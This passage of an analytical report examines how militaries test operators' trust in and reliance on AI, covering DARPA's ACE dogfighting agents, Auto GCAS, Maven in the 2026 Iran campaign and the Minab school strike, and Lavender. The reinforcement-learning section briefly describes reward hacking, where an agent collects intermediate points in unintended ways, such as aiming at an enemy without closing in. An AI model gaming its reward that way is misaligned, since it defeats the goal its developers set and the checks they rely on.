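Reviewers may still disagree about whether a case is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report on discussions with people involved in certifying AI, identifies a lack of objective criteria as a problem because different auditors should ideally reach the same result. Auditors also need strong expertise in safety and data science. To judge a claim about operators, they need expertise in human factors as well. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that the Ministry still has to become "an intelligent customer of AI", so it may not have enough people who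 can find weaknesses in a supplier's argument.

A sound assurance case can also go out of date. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), an American proposal built around explicit claims, treats maintaining assurance as a separate phase that continues throughout operations. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor the AI's performance "at an appropriate rate", but it has no equivalent rule for monitoring how much operators rely on the AI. Operators who caught 97% of errors in the trial may check less carefully after a year without noticing any.

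### Faster testing and unpublished trials

New test policy could make it harder to argue that a trial resembled conditions in service. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, states that realistic live testing of the Ministry's increasingly complex systems is neither practical nor affordable within Britain. The Ministry plans to combine live tests with more simulation. It also expects that some software may need updates within minutes or hours, which would leave no time to repeat a trial with 61 operators.

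Under the same policy, the Ministry wants to collect test data during training, exercises and operations. The policy doesn't mention operators' trust, but if this data included which outputs operators accepted and what they checked beforehand, testers could track reliance for years without changing any exercises. They would still need to find out afterward which outputs had been wrong.

No British program appears to have published a measurement of operators' trust in a learned aid, or reliance on one, before fielding it. The projects the government has publicized focus on the software. The UK government says its AI Model Arena will assess up to 100 models at once on qualities such as performance, reliability and robustness. BABL AI's *UK Conducts Largest-Ever Defence AI Trial Across Land, Sea, and Air* describes a five-day event at Portland Harbour where 200 scientists, military personnel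 and foreign partners collected visual, infrared and radar data to train and validate software for recognizing targets and detecting threats. The article reports no measure of whether operators could tell when the software was wrong.

The Ministry may have run such trials without publishing them. It has a reason for secrecy, because an enemy would want to know how often British crews accept a false target.

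### Allied forces, China and Russia

Australia's policy is similar to Britain's in outline but less detailed. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes a named officer accountable for each AI capability throughout its life. The officer must ensure that an appropriate "control model" governs how the person and the AI work together, and that users' training matches the risk. The policy calls for "robust" testing but doesn't require a test of operators' reliance. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, argues that published doctrine hasn't yet set the standard for a commander who orders a strike on an AI's recommendation.

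NATO's public guidance is also general. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026) gives commanders practical advice on the uses and limits of AI. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) recommends human oversight and rigorous validation, but its handbook can't require member states to test their operators. A NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when Britain published JSP 936. That standard could include a common test of reliance, which would help allies who use the same decision aid.

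There is too little public evidence to compare these practices with those of China or Russia. The UK Ministry of Defence asserts that adversaries will tolerate more safety and ethical risk in their testing than Britain will, but it names no country and cites no evidence. Even if that is true, their operators' trust may be no worse calibrated, because a force willing to run dangerous tests might put its crews under more realistic pressure and learn more about how they behave. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment included Chinese and Russian participants, but they were members of the public, so their answers are weak evidence of how either country's armed forces train or test operators.

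## Pilots and a learned dogfighting program

Britain's Ministry of Defence wants operators to calibrate their trust in AI but has published no measurements of that trust. An American research program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), has published some. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, began ACE in 2019 to develop software that can dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the program also aims to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in that software.

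The software, which its developers call an agent, is a learned policy that flies the aircraft. Pilots rely on it when they leave it in control and do other work. They over-rely on it if they would have flown that part of the fight better themselves, and under-rely on it if they take over when it was flying better than they would have. Developers trained the agents by reinforcement learning, so the Pentagon's operational test manual would not cover them.

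### How the agents learned to fight

ACE began with a contest of simulated dogfights between eight teams' agents. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulator and practice opponents they built at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Some opponents followed hand-written rules. One rule, which an instructor could quickly explain to a pilot, was to slow down sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, so that the enemy would overshoot.

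The best agents had no such rules and learned through reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent receives the state of the fight, such as the two aircraft's positions and speeds, and chooses how to move the controls. It gets a score, and training makes choices that lead to higher total scores more likely. The simulator ran much faster than real time, so an agent could practice many fights in a short time.

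The true score came only at the end of a fight. Developers can award extra points during the fight, but an agent may then collect them in ways nobody intended. For instance, an agent that earns points for aiming its nose at the enemy might keep aiming and never close in to shoot. APL instead started its agents on easier tasks and moved them toward the full dogfight as they improved.

The agents trained by fighting stored copies of their earlier versions. Whenever the newest version won often enough, the software stored a copy of it and began training the next. APL ranked the versions with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A rating measures how strong a version is but not how it fights, so two versions with the same rating could respond quite differently to an enemy behind them.

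*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which switched between several policies, each specialized for one part of a fight. To predict the agent's actions, a pilot would have to know which policy was active and what that policy would do.

Johns Hopkins APL announced that an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the final in August 2020. The pilot flew in a virtual-reality headset. Five wins are not conclusive, since an agent that won only 55% of such fights would still win five in a row about 5% of the time. The contest also measured only skill, because no pilot had to decide whether to leave an agent in control.

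### The X-62A flights

In December 2022 the agents moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. A safety pilot on board could take over. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 AI test flights that month, shared between ACE and a program of its own. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four organizations whose agents flew for ACE. It reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, so a pilot who had learned how an agent behaved in a simulator could have misjudged what it would do in the air.

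ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The line count is a poor guide to how much the agents' behavior changed, because some of the changes may have concerned other software on the aircraft, and retraining can alter an agent's maneuvers without changing any code.

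In 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive maneuvers and went on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

These flights are encouraging evidence about safety but provide little evidence about reliance, because a safety pilot's job is to watch the agent, whereas a combat pilot would have other work to do. There were also only 21 flights. Even if none had involved a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13% per flight at the 95% confidence level. That calculation treats the flights as repeated trials of one system, but the software kept changing.

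### Measuring trust in the L-29

ACE studied pilots in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer that the University of Iowa had fitted with sensors. The pilots worked on a battle-management task while an agent appeared to fly the dogfight. *Automating Flight Control* reports that a safety pilot carried out the agent's control inputs. The pilots may therefore have been trusting the safety pilot to refuse a dangerous command, as well as trusting the agent.

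*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports a live-flight experiment with nine pilots and nine scenarios. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the automation, how much they looked up to check on it, their workload, and how well they did the battle-management task. They found that disengagements, checks and workload could indicate trust during flight, and validated these measures against conventional trust ratings.

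This was more than most trust studies had measured, but the sample was small. If all nine pilots flew all nine scenarios, there were 81 runs. If runs by the same pilot had a correlation of 0.2, the 81 runs would provide about as much information as 31 independent ones.

The researchers had not yet sorted the trust they measured into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust, which would require knowing how well the agent was flying at the time. Gaze is also ambiguous, because a pilot who rarely checks on the agent may trust it or may be too busy to look. Thompson's (2022) thesis at the same university, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined how workload depends on the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks. A tester could use such data to tell trust from overload.

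DARPA also held a "Trust Capstone" in simulators in January 2023 and planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. The capstone results do not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether the trust flights took place. Kohler's account of the 21 flights includes no measurements of pilots' trust.

### Deciding when a pilot trusts the agent too much

The company SoarTech led the first phase of ACE's trust research, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Its next step was to compare pilots' trust with what the agents could do. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, SoarTech's briefing on the work, uses a rule from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. Let A be the agent's chance of success, M the pilot's own chance flying manually, and T the pilot's estimate of A. Then:

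over-trust: T > M > A

under-trust: T < M < A.

Suppose the agent would win 40% of fights from a certain position and the pilot would win 55%. A pilot who thinks the agent would win 70% trusts it too much, because that belief leads to the wrong choice of who should fly. If the agent would instead win 60% and the pilot thinks it would win 95%, the pilot's trust is not too high under the rule, because leaving the agent in control is still the right choice. But it is far too high by Lee and See's definition, and the pilot may check too seldom to notice the agent starting to lose.

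SoarTech designed a simulated helmet display to keep pilots informed. One symbol showed whether the agent rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. A number gave the agent's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and an arrow and tones were meant to warn of hard turns. Pilots found the position symbol useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and the turn warning did not fully work when pilots evaluated the display. The agents also did not all supply the same data, so a display designed for one might not suit another.

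*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a newer experiment, which tested a system for directing pilots' attention. On live flights, pilots did combat-related tasks while simulated agents seemed to control the aircraft. With the attention system on, trust and task performance rose and workload fell. The rise in trust was an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before. Since the agents only seemed to be flying, the results are evidence about the cockpit design more than about reliance on a learned policy.

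### Auto GCAS

The Air Force has a longer record of pilots' trust in a much simpler system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which follows programmed rules. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, pulls up at 5 G with the wings level and hands control back. Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six warning systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They often annoyed pilots by warning too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate did not improve.

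Auto GCAS's designers therefore ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. To find out when a pull-up would feel premature, they had pilots fly toward terrain and pull up when they became uncomfortable. If pilots pull up two seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground, the software can act during those two seconds without annoying them. The designers called this interval the nuisance budget.

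Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots with extensive experience of the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, its familiar maneuver, and two chevrons on the head-up display that move toward each other as an activation approaches. The interviews did not measure whether the pilots relied on the system correctly.

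The Air Force fielded Auto GCAS in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. AFRL then studied F-16 pilots in ordinary units from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarizes the three rounds:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
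| Pilots who had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |

Pilots in ordinary units did not immediately share the test pilots' confidence. In the first year they knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. A test that had asked only test pilots would have missed this. Moderate trust may still have been right at that point. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, judged from the first-year interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, with "a healthy skepticism". The pilots tended to blame its faults on hardware.

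Saves raised pilots' trust the most. A video of the system rescuing a student pilot was a tipping point in the second year. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. But even in the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation, so most knew about its performance from other people. Stories of saves are good evidence that the system works in an emergency, but they don't show how often it pulls up for no reason.

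Pilots' trust continued to rise in the second year, even though they grew concerned about a new type of unwanted activation. By the third year a fix was on the way, and pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over the system.

Part of the rise in trust may come from who answered the surveys. The samples shrank by almost half, and if skeptics were more likely to drop out, trust would seem to grow even if nobody changed their mind. The studies also measured trust more closely than reliance. Lyons's summary doesn't report how often pilots switched the system off.

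Pilots who over-rely on the system might fly lower because it is there. Lyons and colleagues had warned that the chevrons might encourage this, and Ho and colleagues found that the display could change how pilots flew on operations. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). This may have made the dives safer, or it may have let pilots pull out later.

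### What retraining does to trust already measured

Pilots using Auto GCAS could learn one trigger and one maneuver, then use that knowledge for years. When engineers revised the system, they could tell pilots what they had changed. The X-62A's developers fed flight data back into the simulator so that the AI could learn more, according to *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader*. After such retraining, nobody has a list of which maneuvers changed.

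A hypothetical agent shows what this can do to a well-calibrated pilot. The table gives the share of fights won from three equally common starting positions.

| Starting position | Version 1 | Version 2 | Pilot flying manually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 85% | 95% | 80% |
| Even | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Disadvantage | 35% | 15% | 25% |

Version 2 wins 63% of fights, up from 60% for version 1, so a test of the agent alone would show an improvement. But its win rate in fights that start at a disadvantage fell from 35% to 15%. The pilot was right to leave version 1 in control from every position, but should take over from version 2 when at a disadvantage. A pilot who keeps the old habit now over-relies on the agent, even though the pilot's trust hasn't changed since testers found it well calibrated. The pilot would have to see more than 30 fights that start at a disadvantage to tell the drop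 from bad luck.

Testers need to know which of their old measurements still hold after an agent is retrained, even though retraining may leave most of its behavior unchanged and pilots get used to human wingmen who change with experience. They could find out more by running the old and new versions from the same starting positions in a simulator and comparing their maneuvers as well as their wins. Pilots would then need retesting mainly where the versions differ. A few of the comparisons would have to be made in flight because of the differences between simulation and flight already seen in ACE.

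An air force could also freeze one version for a whole deployment, but it would then adapt more slowly to an enemy's tactics, and there is pressure to update agents faster. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, presents a simple simulator meant to let users change an agent's inputs, tasks and training in days instead of months. At that pace, an air force could hardly run a new trust study with nine pilots for each version.

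Engineers can also put fixed limits around whatever is flying the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that does this, tested on the X-62A in September 2024. It enforced the limits in all 14 tests, including those where pilots deliberately tried to break them. Pilots could learn such limits much as they learned Auto GCAS, and the limits would stay the same when the agent was retrained. But human pilots flew these tests, and an agent that stays within safe limits can still choose losing tactics.

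### From one agent to several

According to Search, ACE's agents received complete data about the enemy aircraft instead of having to detect it with sensors, an advantage they would lack in combat. DefenseScoop reported that in a later experiment, the X-62A used live infrared data to make 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. The Air Force is also adding other sensors to the aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Infrared sensors can lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky, so a pilot would have to learn how far to trust an agent in different weather. The ACE flights gave pilots no chance to learn this.

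In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, modified under the VENOM program. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. The modified F-16s will serve DARPA's next program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which is meant to lead to pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft in fights beyond visual range. The L-29 measures will need rethinking for these teams, because a pilot who distrusts one aircraft out of four may take over that one and neglect the rest, and can't check on any of them by looking out of the window.

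Patrick Highland, the first author of the L-29 study, became AIR's program manager that month. The announcement says AIR will work on faster model development and flight tests with several aircraft, and it mentions no plans to measure pilots' trust.

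## Maven and Lavender in wartime targeting

Staff who use targeting software see a mark on an image or an entry in a list and may never learn whether it was right, unlike the pilots in ACE's experiments, who could feel what the agent was doing and take over. The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress that it had more than 50,000 users by May 2026 (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

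### From sensor data to a proposed target

When Project Maven began in 2017, analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video. At first, the Pentagon wanted only models that would alert them when an object of interest appeared. Stanley says detection alone was not enough because analysts were still switching between eight disconnected screens. The Maven Smart System put the work in one place.

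The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a shared picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and people. The software can then propose targets and move them into a workflow for commanders to consider, as Stanley demonstrated in a video described by ABC 17 News. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and drafts attack options, including which munitions to use.

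Contractors trained Maven's vision models on large amounts of imagery and drone video. Maven also uses Claude, a learned language model made by Anthropic, to scan and summarize documents for its users. It is unclear how much of the ranking and matching is learned and how much follows written rules. Testers would need to know, because the Pentagon's manual on operational testing covers vision models but excludes language models.

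Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how people usually review "deliberate" targets, such as bases, which the military selects in advance. Analysts build target lists over many years, and military lawyers scrutinize them. Reviewers check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. There is less time for these checks when a target is moving, and Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI for moving targets and for targets it has not yet identified.

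### Accuracy and speed before 2026

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested it in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's soldiers. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%. These numbers are a poor guide to the models used in 2026, which developers have presumably retrained.

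A soldier who looked only at what that version had marked would have missed tanks the soldier could have recognized unaided. Maven's advantage was that it could search far more imagery than people could. The figures also exclude false alarms, such as trucks that Maven labeled as tanks, and a reviewer deciding whether to approve a strike needs to know how common those are.

Bloomberg also reported that an officer in the corps could sign off on about 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it. That cuts the time per target from two minutes to about 45 seconds. CSET, which studied the corps the same year, found that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match one that had employed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

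These results cover the software's accuracy and the staff's speed. To measure reliance, the testers would also have had to count how many of Maven's wrong identifications the officer rejected at 80 targets an hour and at 30. If the officer caught most errors at the slower pace but few at the faster one, the faster pace would have weakened the review.

### The first day of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that U.S. Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the same period. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

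Many of the targets struck may have come from older lists rather than from the software, so the two figures of 1,000 do not show that staff approved nearly everything it proposed. Even a true acceptance rate near 100% would not prove over-reliance, because staff should accept good proposals.

The pace doesn't reveal how long each review took either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once:

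time per target = reviewers on duty × hours available ÷ number of targets.

Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each target. Staff could also have vetted many fixed sites months earlier, but would still have needed to check shortly before the strike that nothing had changed.

Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Working the full 24 hours without sleep, ten people could have spent about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent less than a minute and a half.

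Stanley told Congress that Maven had helped to cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that the time to synchronize targeting across Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. He didn't say which steps became faster. If staff saved time by no longer copying coordinates between systems, the review of targets may not have suffered. If they spent less time on the intelligence behind each target, they had less chance of finding a mistake.

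He also said that "the question now is not whether it works". His evidence was the number of targets struck, the speed and the growth in users. None of these measures how many targets were correctly chosen. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed but the people behind them might be unable to keep up. That would be a failure of the human-machine team even if every component met its specification.

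Inadequate testing can also cause under-reliance. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing evaluation to meet the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then bypass it.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at about 10:45 local time, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports say the strike killed about 150 to 175 people, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and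 2016.

The most detailed account of the causes of the strike comes from Bloomberg, which in September 2026 cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes Bloomberg's account. The officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline goes too far because the officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not publicly adopted the findings.

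American databases had listed the site as military for years. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a similar finding from the Los Angeles Times. No official responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike. Staff also had to finalize targets much faster than in past wars, using Maven to do in minutes work that once took hours.

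The most specific detail about AI in Erfan's summary is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about the site, which it didn't do. The staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance, much as the Gettysburg's crew could have taken the lack of an IFF reply as a sign that a jet was hostile. The Patriot crews made a different error in 2003, when they accepted a wrong label.

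Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data "nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the company is right about Maven's role, the staff relied on a function Maven did not have. A trial that seeded only false detections would not have exposed that reliance. Testers would have had to put outdated records in the database and see whether reviewers looked for newer images or waited for a warning.

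After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Erfan regards this as a fix for the gap investigators found. The function could well catch some errors, but reviewers may check less once they know it is there. Testers would need to measure how often it misses a problem and what reviewers do when it flags nothing.

#### Who or what proposed the target

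Public evidence does not show whether a person, an old list or software proposed the school as a target. In March, Futurism, citing The New York Times, reported a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials called it human error. The finding does not explain why the school was on that day's target list.

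Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the human analysts who had built target lists before the war. The sources thought the compound had probably been on such a list, but much of their account describes how the military normally selects targets, not records of how it selected this one.

Reports also differ on what Claude did in the campaign. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder reported that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference may be partly one of wording, because a point of interest can become a target after an officer accepts it. Neither report establishes that Claude suggested the school as a target.

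Albergotti's account is compatible with the review's finding of over-reliance. Analysts could have put the compound on a list years earlier, and other staff could have trusted Maven in February to catch the mistake. That misplaced trust would be a failure of calibration, separate from the analysts' intelligence failure, and asking only whether AI chose the target would not reveal it.

More reviewers might not have helped. Three reviewers who each independently catch half of all errors will together miss one in eight. But if all three read the same outdated entry and none looks further, they may miss half of the errors, just as a single reviewer would.

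Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. It is not known whether anyone asked for a computer-vision comparison of the images. If nobody did, staff expected help from a check that Maven did not perform and did not use one that might have revealed the school.

#### Official replies

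The administration has given few answers. Trump initially suggested Iran was responsible. Asked about the strike in March, Hegseth said the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment.

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. They also asked whether, if so, a person had verified the target, according to Common Dreams. Confirmation that a person had verified it would reveal little without details of what that person had looked at.

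The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Egypt Independent reported that, according to lawmakers, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. A Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg in September that the incident was still under investigation.

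Members of Congress have had trouble learning how the military used AI in the wider war. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, as saying he is confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. He may be right, but human crews were also in the loop when Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

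Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September similarly told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was apparently the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), whose witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and other organizations. The commission investigates human rights and doesn't write the rules for military testing, so the hearing could add pressure for better tests but not require them.

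### Early Maven use in Somalia and Syria

One disaster is weak evidence about whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to answer that question for Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's models in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published the study with The Intercept, whose version is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased with Maven's introduction, and found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

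The study is stronger evidence against the advocates' claim than for the claim that Maven caused the increase. The number of American strikes that Maven aided remains classified, which rules out the most useful comparison, between strikes with and without Maven at the same time and place. Other changes may also have contributed to the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. If looser rules lead to twice as many strikes, civilian deaths can double even when each strike is as accurate as before.

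Even a sound comparison of strikes would not separate the machine's errors from the reviewers'. If harm per strike rose after Maven arrived, the models might have marked more civilians, or they might have marked the same share while analysts checked less carefully. Better models would address the first problem, but fixing the second would require changing how people use them.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 case from Syria in which Maven's output may have been right. During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

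Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of object detection would count its output as a success. But the detection didn't establish whether the men inside were a threat. Making Maven better at finding vehicles won't prevent a commander from mistakenly relying on a correct detection as evidence of hostility.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. If that is so, investigators can't study how operators relied on AI in those strikes, because they don't know which decisions to examine.

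### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published the clearest public account of a military that reportedly checked a decision aid's accuracy and then relaxed human review. Citing Israeli intelligence officers, the magazine reported that Israel's military used a system called Lavender, which learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants too. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission included the article in its hearing record.

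The officers said intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found it right about 90% of the time. The army then authorized wide use of Lavender's lists. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of what the analysts opened and how long they spent on each case.

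If the magazine's account is right, the sample check tested Lavender itself. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 900 of them correctly. The table shows what three invented groups of reviewers might do with the same list.

| How reviewers work | Wrong marks rejected, of 100 | Right marks rejected, of 900 | Approved targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
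| Confirm only that the target is a man | 10 | 0 | 90.9% |
| Search for independent evidence | 80 | 45 | 97.7% |

A sample taken before the review would show 90% accuracy for all three groups. To tell the groups apart, testers would have to record the reviewers' decisions and use a more reliable method to determine whether each person was a militant. The check for sex can reveal a mistake only when the person is a woman or a girl, so it misses any man the system has mistaken for a militant.

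The 90% figure is also uncertain. If the staff had checked 300 people and found 270 correct marks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 93%. That range assumes the checkers knew the right answers. If they used the same intelligence as the software, they may have repeated some of its mistakes and counted them as correct. The sample also applies only to the way the army used Lavender at the time. If commanders later lowered the rating required to mark someone, a larger share of the marks would probably be wrong.

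Knowing that the aid is right 90% of the time could even encourage a reviewer to approve everything. As with the aid in the first section, if all mistakes count equally, a reviewer can beat a 90% score only by rejecting wrong marks at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right ones. That is very hard to do in 20 seconds, so approving everything may give the best score. But the mistakes are not equally bad. If killing a wrongly marked person is more than nine times as bad as sparing a militant, a 90% chance of being right doesn't justify a strike, and the reviewer should reject any mark that further evidence doesn't support.

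Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues more broadly that tests of AI models reveal little about how people behave under time pressure in a military hierarchy, and that they don't adequately capture over-reliance or the gradual loss of operators' skills. A reviewer at Central Command or in an Israeli intelligence unit also has a commander waiting for targets, a pressure that is absent when someone scores a sample of the software's output.

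Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use lack of time to excuse a failure to take legally required precautions. Time limits also matter in testing, because reviewers may know exactly which targets deserve doubt and still approve them when opening the latest satellite image takes longer than they have.

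Testers can measure how much time a review needs by giving similar groups of trained reviewers the same cases, with errors planted in them, and a different time limit per case. Suppose reviewers catch 10% of the errors in 20 seconds, 45% in two minutes and 92% in ten minutes. If the standard is 90%, only the ten-minute limit meets it. A force that wants to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours would then need seven people reviewing at all times. With two, it could properly review only 288.

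## AI agents for command and control

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that receives a goal and determines how to reach it. Unlike a simpler decision aid, which takes in an image and returns a label, an agent can use tools (such as a sensor or a database), keep a memory of earlier work, split a job into subtasks and hand some of them to other agents. A reviewer using Maven can check a proposed target against an image or a database entry, but an agent's output is harder to check because it comes from a chain of steps.

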